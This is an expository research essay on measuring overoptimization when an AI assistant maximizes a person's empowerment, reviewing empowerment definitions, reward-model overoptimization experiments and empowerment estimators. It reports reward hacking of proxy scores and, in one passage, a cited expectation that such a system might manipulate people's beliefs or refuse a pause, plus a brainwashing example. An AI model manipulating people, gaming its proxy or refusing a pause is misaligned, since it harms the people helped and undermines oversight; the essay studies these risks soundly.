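# Experiments to measure overoptimization in assistants that maximize human empowerment

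## Empowerment as an assistant's objective, and why its limits need measuring

In AI research, empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. It is the most information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. Some researchers propose AI assistants that maximize the empowerment of the person they work with, instead of guessing what the person wants and pursuing that. Outside toy environments, an assistant can only estimate empowerment, which is itself a proxy for what the person wants. Beyond some point, optimizing a proxy harder often does harm. Researchers have measured where that point falls for other proxies, but nobody appears to have published the same measurement for an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment, although the components needed for the experiment exist.

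### What empowerment measures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a general-purpose goal for artificial agents that would not need to be redesigned for each task. They based it on channel capacity, a concept from communication theory. When a sender transmits a signal over a noisy channel, mutual information is the average number of bits of information that the received signal gives about the sent one. It is zero if the output is the same whatever the input, and one bit if the receiver can always tell which of two equally likely signals was sent. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing signals can achieve.

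Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as the line. The agent sends a sequence of actions, and what comes out is the agent's sensor reading some steps later. Later authors mostly use the state of the world in place of the sensor reading. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A ; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of T actions starting from s, S_T is the state T steps later, I is mutual information, and the maximum runs over every probability distribution from which the agent could draw its action sequence. The mutual information equals H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s). That is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows its actions. High empowerment therefore takes many possible outcomes and reliable control over which of them happens.

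In a grid where every move works as intended, the remaining uncertainty is zero, so a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states they can reach in T steps. If they can reach 8 states, their empowerment is log2 8 = 3 bits. If an assistant moves a block and they can then reach 16, it rises to 4 bits. Each doubling adds one bit, and going from 8 states to 9 adds only 0.17. Noise lowers empowerment. Someone choosing between two cells on a slippery floor, who lands in the intended cell 90% of the time and in the other one otherwise, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

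In one of the original empowerment experiments, an agent on an endless grid could step in four directions or stand still. In five steps it could reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent could push and perceive, and empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 distinguishable outcomes. The agent could still reach only the same 61 cells, so the whole gain came from the different places where the box might end up. Empowerment would rise by the same amount whether or not anybody cared where the box was. This is harmless when empowerment is a rule of thumb for a creature that should keep its options open, but it may not be when empowerment is an assistant's objective.

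Empowerment measures what a person could do, because its definition takes a maximum. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum. Their effective empowerment is the mutual information between the person's current action and a future state, computed from how the person actually behaves. They draw the future state at a random distance ahead and sum the information over the interaction, giving later steps less weight. Without the random distance and the sum, someone who can reach 16 cells but only ever heads for two of them, equally often, has 4 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of effective empowerment. Clearing a path to 16 more cells that they never visit raises their empowerment to 5 bits and leaves their effective empowerment at 1.

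Myers and colleagues chose this version partly for convenience, since an assistant can sample what a person does but not what a more capable person would do. Because the score depends on the person's habits, an assistant can also raise it by getting the person to act more variably, which may or may not help them.

The definition of empowerment is still disputed. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals and ignores bounded rationality, meaning that people often fail to find or follow the best plan. Their alternative scores how likely the person is to attain each of a wide set of possible goals, with a discount for delay. It then raises each score to a power, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain gets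 log2 k, so the two measures agree in simple cases like the grid. They differ when control is unreliable and people are fallible. With the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham favor, and ignoring delay, 16 goals that the person attains half the time give 2 bits, compared with 3 bits for 8 certain goals. Their paper is theoretical and leaves estimation at scale and empirical tests to a companion paper.

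### Helping without knowing the goal

In the assistance setting, a person pursues a goal, not always competently, and an assistant acts in the same environment. The assistant observes the state but never the goal. In Myers and colleagues' version, it also observes the person's actions. In a small example by Du and colleagues, a simulated human (a program that plays the person) heads greedily for a target cell on a grid, but heavy blocks stand in the way. Only the assistant can move the blocks, one adjacent space at a time.

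Assistants usually infer a person's goal from their behavior and then help with it. Du and colleagues illustrate the risk of inferring the wrong goal with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, the robot guesses B, and the person gets no help. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The hope is that when an assistant cannot tell which of several places the person is trying to reach, it can make all of them reachable and let the person choose.

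The gridworld results give the hope some support. With the simulated human in the center of the grid and a block on each side, an assistant that tried to infer the human's goal, treating every cell as a possibility, succeeded in 50% of trials. It usually failed by putting a block on top of the true goal, after which the human stood waiting beside it and gave no further clues. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded every time, but it was slower, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.27 for the inference method's successful runs. When the inference method had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps. In this toy world with one trapped person, maximizing empowerment therefore helped when the assistant was very uncertain about the goal, and was slower otherwise.

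There is also a theorem. Myers and colleagues prove that, for a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the reward the person collects averaged over the rewards they might have, and β says how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. Raising E therefore raises a floor under J. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards follow a uniform distribution, so that no region of the state space matters more than another in advance. Real people's goals are surely not like that. The bound also concerns an average over goals and gives no protection to a particular person with a particular goal. Myers and colleagues name the difficulty themselves, with the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of where to go on vacation, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages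 children on those grounds.

### Goodhart's law and the shape of the curve

The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives the example of exams. Exam results normally track what students know, but students with strong enough incentives may also cheat, which raises their results without adding to their knowledge.

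To plot overoptimization, an experimenter needs four terms. The proxy is the score the assistant optimizes, here an estimate of the person's empowerment. The gold measure is the score the experimenter cares about and the assistant never sees, here mainly how often the person reaches their goals. Optimization pressure is how hard the assistant maximizes the proxy. A simple way to set it is to have the assistant draw n candidate plans and keep the one with the highest estimated empowerment, so a larger n means more pressure. The peak is the pressure at which the gold measure is highest.

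Overoptimization is the stretch in which the proxy still rises while the gold measure falls, and it can be seen by plotting both scores against optimization pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person reaches their goal 40% of the time at n = 1, where the assistant does no selection. At n = 16 the assistant mostly clears obstacles, and the person succeeds 75% of the time. Beyond that, estimated empowerment keeps climbing, but the highest-scoring plans become increasingly odd. Some exploit errors in the estimate, and others keep the person's options open by keeping them away from where they were going. At n = 1,000 the person succeeds 30% of the time, which is worse than with no selection. In this example, success peaks somewhere near n = 16.

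Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew curves of this kind for reward models, the learned scores that developers use to train chatbots. Karwowski and colleagues looked for them in a large set of small simulated environments, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as pressure increased. They call the effect common but not universal, so we can't infer from their results whether an empowerment-maximizing assistant has a peak within the range of pressure that anybody will apply.

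Heitzig and Potham (2025), who advocate this approach, recommend maximizing human power "softly" in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which means favoring higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one. Even so, they expect that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse a pause. They consider it unclear whether these actions are undesirable, since the system would take them only when they increase total human power. The proxy cannot settle that question because it scores all of these actions as improvements, but an independent gold measure can provide some evidence.

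### Two predictions about the curve

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, thinks empowerment largely escapes Goodhart's law. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) starts from instrumental convergence, the observation that agents with very different final goals seek many of the same means, such as staying alive, knowledge and wealth. Cannell argues that the further ahead an agent plans, the more the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on one path, which empowerment directly estimates. Optimizing harder for most proxies drives the outcomes that score best further from the ones people want, but optimizing for empowerment should bring them together because the different goals converge on it. An assistant would then not need a detailed model of human values, which Cannell considers safer because a mistake about specific values could lock in something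 disastrous. He grants that bad approximations of empowerment could break the convergence, but considers them less likely to be used.

Cannell's post described curiosity, social status and even fun as derivable from empowerment. In a comment under it, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts this as an explanation of why evolution gave people these drives but thinks it is false as an account of what people want. He argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI with an empowerment objective "would want different things for us, than we want for ourselves". Its objective would favor a person accumulating resources and never spending them, and would also favor the person wanting to do so. Byrnes compares an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for the person to keep for life with one that spends Monday brainwashing the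 person into being more power-hungry. Both leave the person more effective from Tuesday on, and he does not see how the formula would distinguish between them.

Cannell concedes that the objective favors saving over spending, and suggests tuning its discount rate to match people's own or using learned human values for the short term, which is why the title says "almost". On brainwashing, he answers that an AI more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself. They still disagree mostly about the wants that depart from empowerment. Cannell expects those to be the least stable as humanity changes, while Byrnes thinks they determine whether the future is worth having.

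For an assistant helping with ordinary tasks, Byrnes's point looks stronger, because finishing almost anything uses up options. Du and colleagues note that on a bounded grid, empowerment is highest at the center and lowest in a corner. A person who wants to sit in the corner therefore wants a less empowered position, and an assistant that optimizes empowerment strongly enough can have reason to keep the corner blocked.

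The two arguments imply different curves. If Cannell is right, the person's success should rise with optimization pressure and level off, and any fall should shrink as the planning horizon lengthens and the estimate of empowerment improves. If Byrnes is right, success should peak and then fall even when the assistant computes empowerment exactly, with the losses concentrated on goals that require giving up options. Testing which is right requires separating estimator error, the gap between estimated and exact empowerment, from objective mismatch, the gap between exact empowerment and what the person wants. If the experimenter draws goals evenly from the whole grid, as in Myers and colleagues' theorem, the average may hide losses for the few people who want to stay in a corner.

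Cannell and Byrnes were not making claims about gridworlds, so a small experiment can only partly address their disagreement. Cannell's convergence claim is about long horizons, so a curve that turned down in a twenty-move game would not refute it. If the curve never turned down, that would only partly answer Byrnes's worry, because a simulated human with a fixed goal cannot be persuaded to want something else.

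## How overoptimization was measured for reward models

A reward model learns to score a chatbot's answers from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Measuring reliably when optimizing that score starts to make the answers worse would require a great many new human judgments, collected at many levels of optimization pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a larger reward model in place of human judges.

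### The setup

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its early assistant InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the truth, which makes it the gold measure. The experiment then had four steps:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers, answered a broad range of prompts. This model, before any further optimization, is the base policy.
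2. The gold model compared pairs of these answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, to make 100,000 comparisons.
3. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones did little better than chance, so the researchers dropped them.
4. They optimized the base policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score as the pressure rose.

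Gao and colleagues applied optimization pressure by best-of-n selection, described earlier, and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They shifted all the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of one.

One of the sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, a single draw gave a ramble about mussels. Among 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold score jumps around on a single prompt, and the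 smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model is not a perfect judge of riddles, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

### Measuring pressure in nats

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the n in best-of-n sampling, so Gao and colleagues plotted both methods against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. For each output, take the logarithm of the factor by which optimization changed its probability; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs of the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

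For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer on the proxy. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the winner and the other n − 1 must score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n for the winner,

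KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 nats at n = 1, about 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. At large n, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats.

The formula is accurate only when the same answer practically never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the base policy has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The difference hardly matters for paragraphs of text, but it matters for an assistant in a small gridworld. With 5 possible actions and plans three moves long, there are only 125 plans. If the base policy chooses evenly among them, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 125, or 4.8 nats, and the formula passes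 that value at about n = 340. An experimenter can instead calculate the exact KL divergence from the probability that best-of-n selects each plan. When no two plans have the same score, that probability is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the plan and G is the chance that it scores lower.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their fits in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score to zero at d = 0. They found the two formulas by trying out candidates. The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, this is where a − 2b·d = 0. For reinforcement learning, it is where a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1 and its height is b·d.

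| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which gold is back to the base level | a/b | exp(a/b) |

(The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum best-of-n scores gives a/(2b), which is where the peak falls, not how high it is.)

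With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 147. If a better proxy halves b, the peak is twice as high but moves to d = 4, which is 16 nats or about n = 24 million. A moderately better proxy can therefore put the peak beyond any n that is practical to test, and the measured curve would then appear to have no peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it extrapolated well when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. This is the best evidence for the formula, though the test was a little less severe than it seems from the sixtyfold increase in n, because d only rose from 2.4 to 3.2. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization, but Gao and colleagues kept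 it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What changed the curve, and what did not

Larger proxies had a later and higher peak, because *b* fell as the proxies grew, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, *a* and *b* both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every proxy size and only *b* changed.

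More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

Policy size mattered surprisingly little. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result is tentative.

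They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs reached higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. The penalty had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend heavily on the training settings.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past it. A policy can move far from the base model in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a lot. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score. So "overoptimization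 begins at 5 nats" means little unless the method is also stated. An experiment that applies optimization pressure in several ways should plot the gold measure against both the proxy score and KL divergence.

### Why noise alone gives no peak

One might think that any error in the proxy eventually ruins the optimization, since harder selection picks out more of the error. Gao and colleagues show that the simplest kind of error does not do this. Suppose that the proxy is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the average gold score is

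E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This is an upward-sloping straight line in c. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of 1,000 answers has a proxy score about 4.6 above average and a gold score about 2.3 above average. A perfect proxy would have raised the gold score by 3.2. The noise removes almost a third of that gain, but a larger n still always helps. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is the same for every answer does even less damage, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

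Since their gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else was involved. They attribute most of b to the proxy failing on answers unlike those it was trained on.

A normally distributed gold score is an awkward assumption when the person an assistant helps either reaches a goal or does not. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers any gold score with an upper and a lower limit. It shows that if the error is normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score never falls as n grows. An error of 10 is then so much rarer than an error of 9 that an extreme proxy score is good evidence of a good answer. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally likely. An extreme proxy score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the gold score under best-of-n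 returns to the base policy's average as n grows. If some intermediate n did better than that average, the gold score must peak and then fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had proved a similar result for optimization under a KL penalty.

Whether the errors are independent of answer quality matters as much as the tails of their distribution. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed but larger for bad answers than for good ones, best-of-n selection with a large n can do worse than random selection, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad answers with large errors.

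### Other shapes the curve can take

A rise followed by a fall is one of four shapes that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive for best-of-n and related methods. To see which applies, rank the base policy's answers by proxy score and plot the gold score against the rank. Under their smoothness conditions, the shape depends on the slopes at the two ends of this plot:

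- If gold does not fall with rank at either end, more pressure always helps.
- If gold rises with rank at the bottom and falls at the top, the curve has a peak.
- If gold does not rise with rank at either end, any optimization does harm, and the best choice is the base policy.
- If gold falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the curve dips and then recovers.

Khalaf and colleagues also go too far in stating that the curve can turn at most once for any gold score with upper and lower limits. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the plot of gold score against proxy rank, and that plot can have several. Suppose that plans in the lower half by proxy score succeed 30% of the time, and plans between the 50th and 99th percentiles succeed 80% of the time. Plans in the top 1% succeed only 20% of the time, except that the top 0.01% always succeed. Best-of-n then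 succeeds 54% of the time at n = 1, 76% at n = 5, 24% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. An experimenter who stopped at the first fall would have reported a peak near n = 5 and missed the later rise. Real proxies need not behave like this, but a measured curve is evidence only about the range of n it covers.

The plot of gold against rank gives Q(u), the average gold score of answers at rank u. The average gold score of best-of-n is the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) over u from 0 to 1. One pool of answers, each with a proxy score and a gold score, therefore gives the whole curve of gold score against n, up to the size of the pool. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% by proxy score, so a fault confined to those answers can greatly change the gold score of best-of-n while barely affecting the proxy's average accuracy.

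Results from two studies suggest, like Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, that a peak within the tested range is far from guaranteed. Khalaf and colleagues repeated a version of the original experiment with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some runs showed a peak, and in others the proxy conflicted with the gold measure from the start. Gui and colleagues tested 13 existing reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The proxy's top-ranked answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a code-writing task. One of the six had a clear peak at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others got worse as soon as n exceeded 1, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The combinations that showed no problem may still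 have peaks beyond n = 32, which is only about 2.5 nats.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether overoptimization can occur without a separate proxy. Direct alignment methods train the language model on human comparisons without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues applied three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) to a summarization task, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how strongly training kept the model close to the base policy. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

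Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the runs with a loose constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable. In direct alignment the same network also serves as the implicit reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy too.

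Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The hump seems robust across these settings, but the data provide little evidence about its exact mathematical form. Anyone fitting a new kind of proxy should try both formulas and not conclude much from which one fits better.

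### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons, and the optimized policy stays within a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Two limits produce this. In their model, the gold scores of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves at most K nats from the base can raise its average gold score by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so at best the policy can learn which of those is best. That answer scores about σ√(2·log 2M) above average when all of them are possible answers to the prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies,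 so the KL budget should grow in step with log M. Beyond that point, a larger budget doesn't increase the possible gain, while a smaller budget reduces it.

The theory explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. To prove that the rate is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that is better calibrated than real ones, because it equals the expected gold score given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy too hard is wasteful but doesn't lower the expected gold score.

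They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A soft version of selection gave similar results. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's peak gain slightly better than √(log M) did.

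These fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M. They also test only half of the formula, since they relate the peak gain to M alone, not to M and K jointly. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxies with the least data were trained on two prompts and those with the most on 1,000. The number of comparisons and the variety of prompts therefore grew together, and the fits can't separate their effects. Still, a large increase in data probably supports only a small increase in gain.

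### What carries over to empowerment

Most of the experimental design transfers directly to assistants that maximize empowerment. An experimenter can hide the gold measure from the assistant, build a series of proxies of increasing quality, optimize one base policy against each, and record the proxy and gold scores as optimization pressure rises. The experimenter can also choose a formula from results at moderate pressure and test it at much higher pressure, and can estimate the best-of-n curve from one pool of scored candidates.

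An empowerment proxy, though, differs from a reward model in what it learns from. A reward model learns from labels supplied by the gold measure, so with enough data and capacity it should converge on gold. All the overoptimization in the original experiment therefore came from estimator error. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their setup leaves out the ways labels can differ from what people really want. An empowerment proxy never learns from the gold measure. It is estimated from a world model, which predicts the results of actions, or from recorded experience of what the person did and what happened next. More experience brings the estimate closer to exact empowerment, which is not the same as the person's success. If this objective mismatch is large, improving the estimator would move the peak outward only up to a point. The original curves don't show where that point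 is, and there is no particular reason to expect the √(log M) rule to hold when M counts recorded moves instead of comparisons.

The gold measure also differs. A chatbot's answer gets the same gold score every time, but an assistant's plan unfolds over many steps while the person is also acting, so it can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Each point on the curve therefore needs repeated runs. Wahi notes that for agents the "output" in this kind of analysis can be a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, as long as the environment and the available actions stay fixed. The KL divergence still makes sense for trajectories. If the person and the environment respond in the same way to the same history, their probabilities cancel, and the divergence depends only on changes in the assistant's choices. Those changes add up over the steps, so best-of-n at every move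 applies much stronger optimization pressure than a single choice among complete plans.

The best-of-n curve falls without limit as d grows, but a success rate cannot go below zero. If the person succeeds 40% of the time with the unoptimized assistant, the gain can only lie between −40 and +60 percentage points. Rafailov and colleagues fitted win rates, which are also bounded, and the formula worked over the range they measured, so it is a reasonable starting guess around the peak. Far beyond the peak, the success rate has to level off, so including those points in the fit would misplace the peak.

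## Estimates of empowerment as the proxy

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment needs a score to maximize. Researchers have proposed several scores that fail in different ways, so the choice among them may affect the shape of the curve as much as the optimization pressure does.

### Exact channel capacity

In a small grid, an experimenter can compute empowerment exactly. The inputs are the person's possible action sequences of length T and, for each sequence, the probability of every end state. Without noise, it is enough to count the distinct end states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). With noise, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Jung, Polani and Stone set out for empowerment in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012):

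1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each end state is overall, p(s′).
3. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) · log[p(s′|a) / p(s′)], which measures how much its end states differ from the overall mix.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by exp(d(a)), rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, and return to step 2.

The average of d(a) is the information that the actions currently carry, and it rises toward the channel capacity with each pass. The program stops when the probabilities change by less than a set tolerance. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) used a tolerance of 10⁻¹² for a gridworld with four rooms.

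Suppose that a person can go left, go right or leap. Going left always leads to the left room, going right always leads to the right room, and leaping leads to either with equal probability. If all three actions are equally likely, they carry 0.67 bits of information about which room the person ends up in. The leap has d = 0, because its distribution over rooms matches the overall distribution, while left and right each have d = 1 bit. One pass therefore changes the probabilities of left, right and leap to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which gives 0.8 bits. The next two passes give 0.89 and 0.94 bits. With further passes, the value approaches 1 bit as the probability of leaping approaches 0.

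The amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five moves and 9.8 million of ten, and the experimenter has to repeat the calculation for every state the assistant might bring about.

Even the exact value can mislead, because empowerment is defined over whole sequences of actions chosen in advance. Suppose a ferry drops a person at the north or south dock at random. From the north dock, a left turn leads to the market and a right turn to the station, and from the south dock these are reversed. If the person must choose the turn before the crossing, either choice is equally likely to lead to either place, so empowerment is 0 bits. If they can see which dock they are at before turning, they can always reach the place they want, which gives them 1 bit of control.

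*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version that allows for this. This version adds up, over the T steps, the information that the person's actions so far carry about the next state, given everything that has already happened. The total can't exceed T times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Because it counts the whole path and not just the end point, the closed-loop value is 11.6 bits on the endless grid where a person can reach 61 cells in five moves, compared with 5.93 bits for the original definition.

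The experimenter therefore has to choose one definition of exact empowerment before drawing any curves. The definition should also specify what the assistant does during the T steps, since an assistant that keeps moving things changes what the person can reach. The simplest convention is to have it stand still after it carries out its plan.

### Estimates from random rollouts

Du and colleagues estimated empowerment in their gridworld by running 1,000 rollouts (simulated runs from a given state) with random human moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. This requires a simulator and a list of the person's possible moves, but no probabilities.

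Sampling misses some end states. On the endless grid, only one of the 3,125 sequences leads to each of the four farthest cells. On average, 100 rollouts reach about 33 of the 61 cells and 1,000 reach about 55, so the estimates are roughly 5.1 and 5.8 bits instead of 5.93. The shortfall is largest where the person has the most options, and the estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of rollouts. With few rollouts, the assistant can therefore hardly tell a position with a fair number of options from one with a great many.

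Counting fails altogether in continuous environments, because no two noisy runs end in exactly the same place. For these, Du and colleagues replaced the count with a variance:

score(s) = Var(S_T | s, random human actions)

They tested it in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site. From each state they ran 10 rollouts and took the variance of the lander's final positions, which required little enough computation to do while a person was playing. They also compared the score with the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum stood upright. The method assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere and weak compared with the effects of actions, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

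The variance can mislead even without noise, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are and not how many there are. In a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10, a person who can reach only the two ends has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of empowerment, while a person who can reach all 11 cells has a variance of 10 and 3.46 bits. An assistant that maximizes the variance would choose the first situation. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, switching from the count to the variance lengthened the average trip from 4.8 to 6.71 steps when the human started trapped in the center.

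Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed scores that an assistant can learn by watching, without a simulator. They call the number of states the person can reach within n steps "discrete choice". Their "entropic choice" is the entropy of the person's state n steps ahead:

EC(s) = H(S_(t+n) | s) = −Σ p(s′) log p(s′)

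The entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the count, and it gives little weight to states that the person rarely reaches. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate it from the person's actual behavior. When an assistant is present, they also condition it on the assistant's actions, since otherwise the assistant could raise the score by varying its own behavior.

Entropic choice omits the term H(S_(t+n) | A, s), which mutual information subtracts, so the two are equal only in a world without noise. To save computation, Franzmeyer and colleagues also use "immediate choice", the entropy of the person's next action, which assumes that every action leads to a different state. Under this measure, someone in a locked room who randomly presses buttons that do nothing would score as high as someone choosing randomly among the same number of doors that open.

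Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, implemented several of these scores side by side and added a sampled estimate of the mutual information itself. All four of their scores assume that the person moves uniformly at random. They describe the sampled information as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but in general it is only a lower bound on empowerment. Effective empowerment can be lower than the sampled information, as in the earlier example of someone who can reach 16 cells and only ever heads for two.

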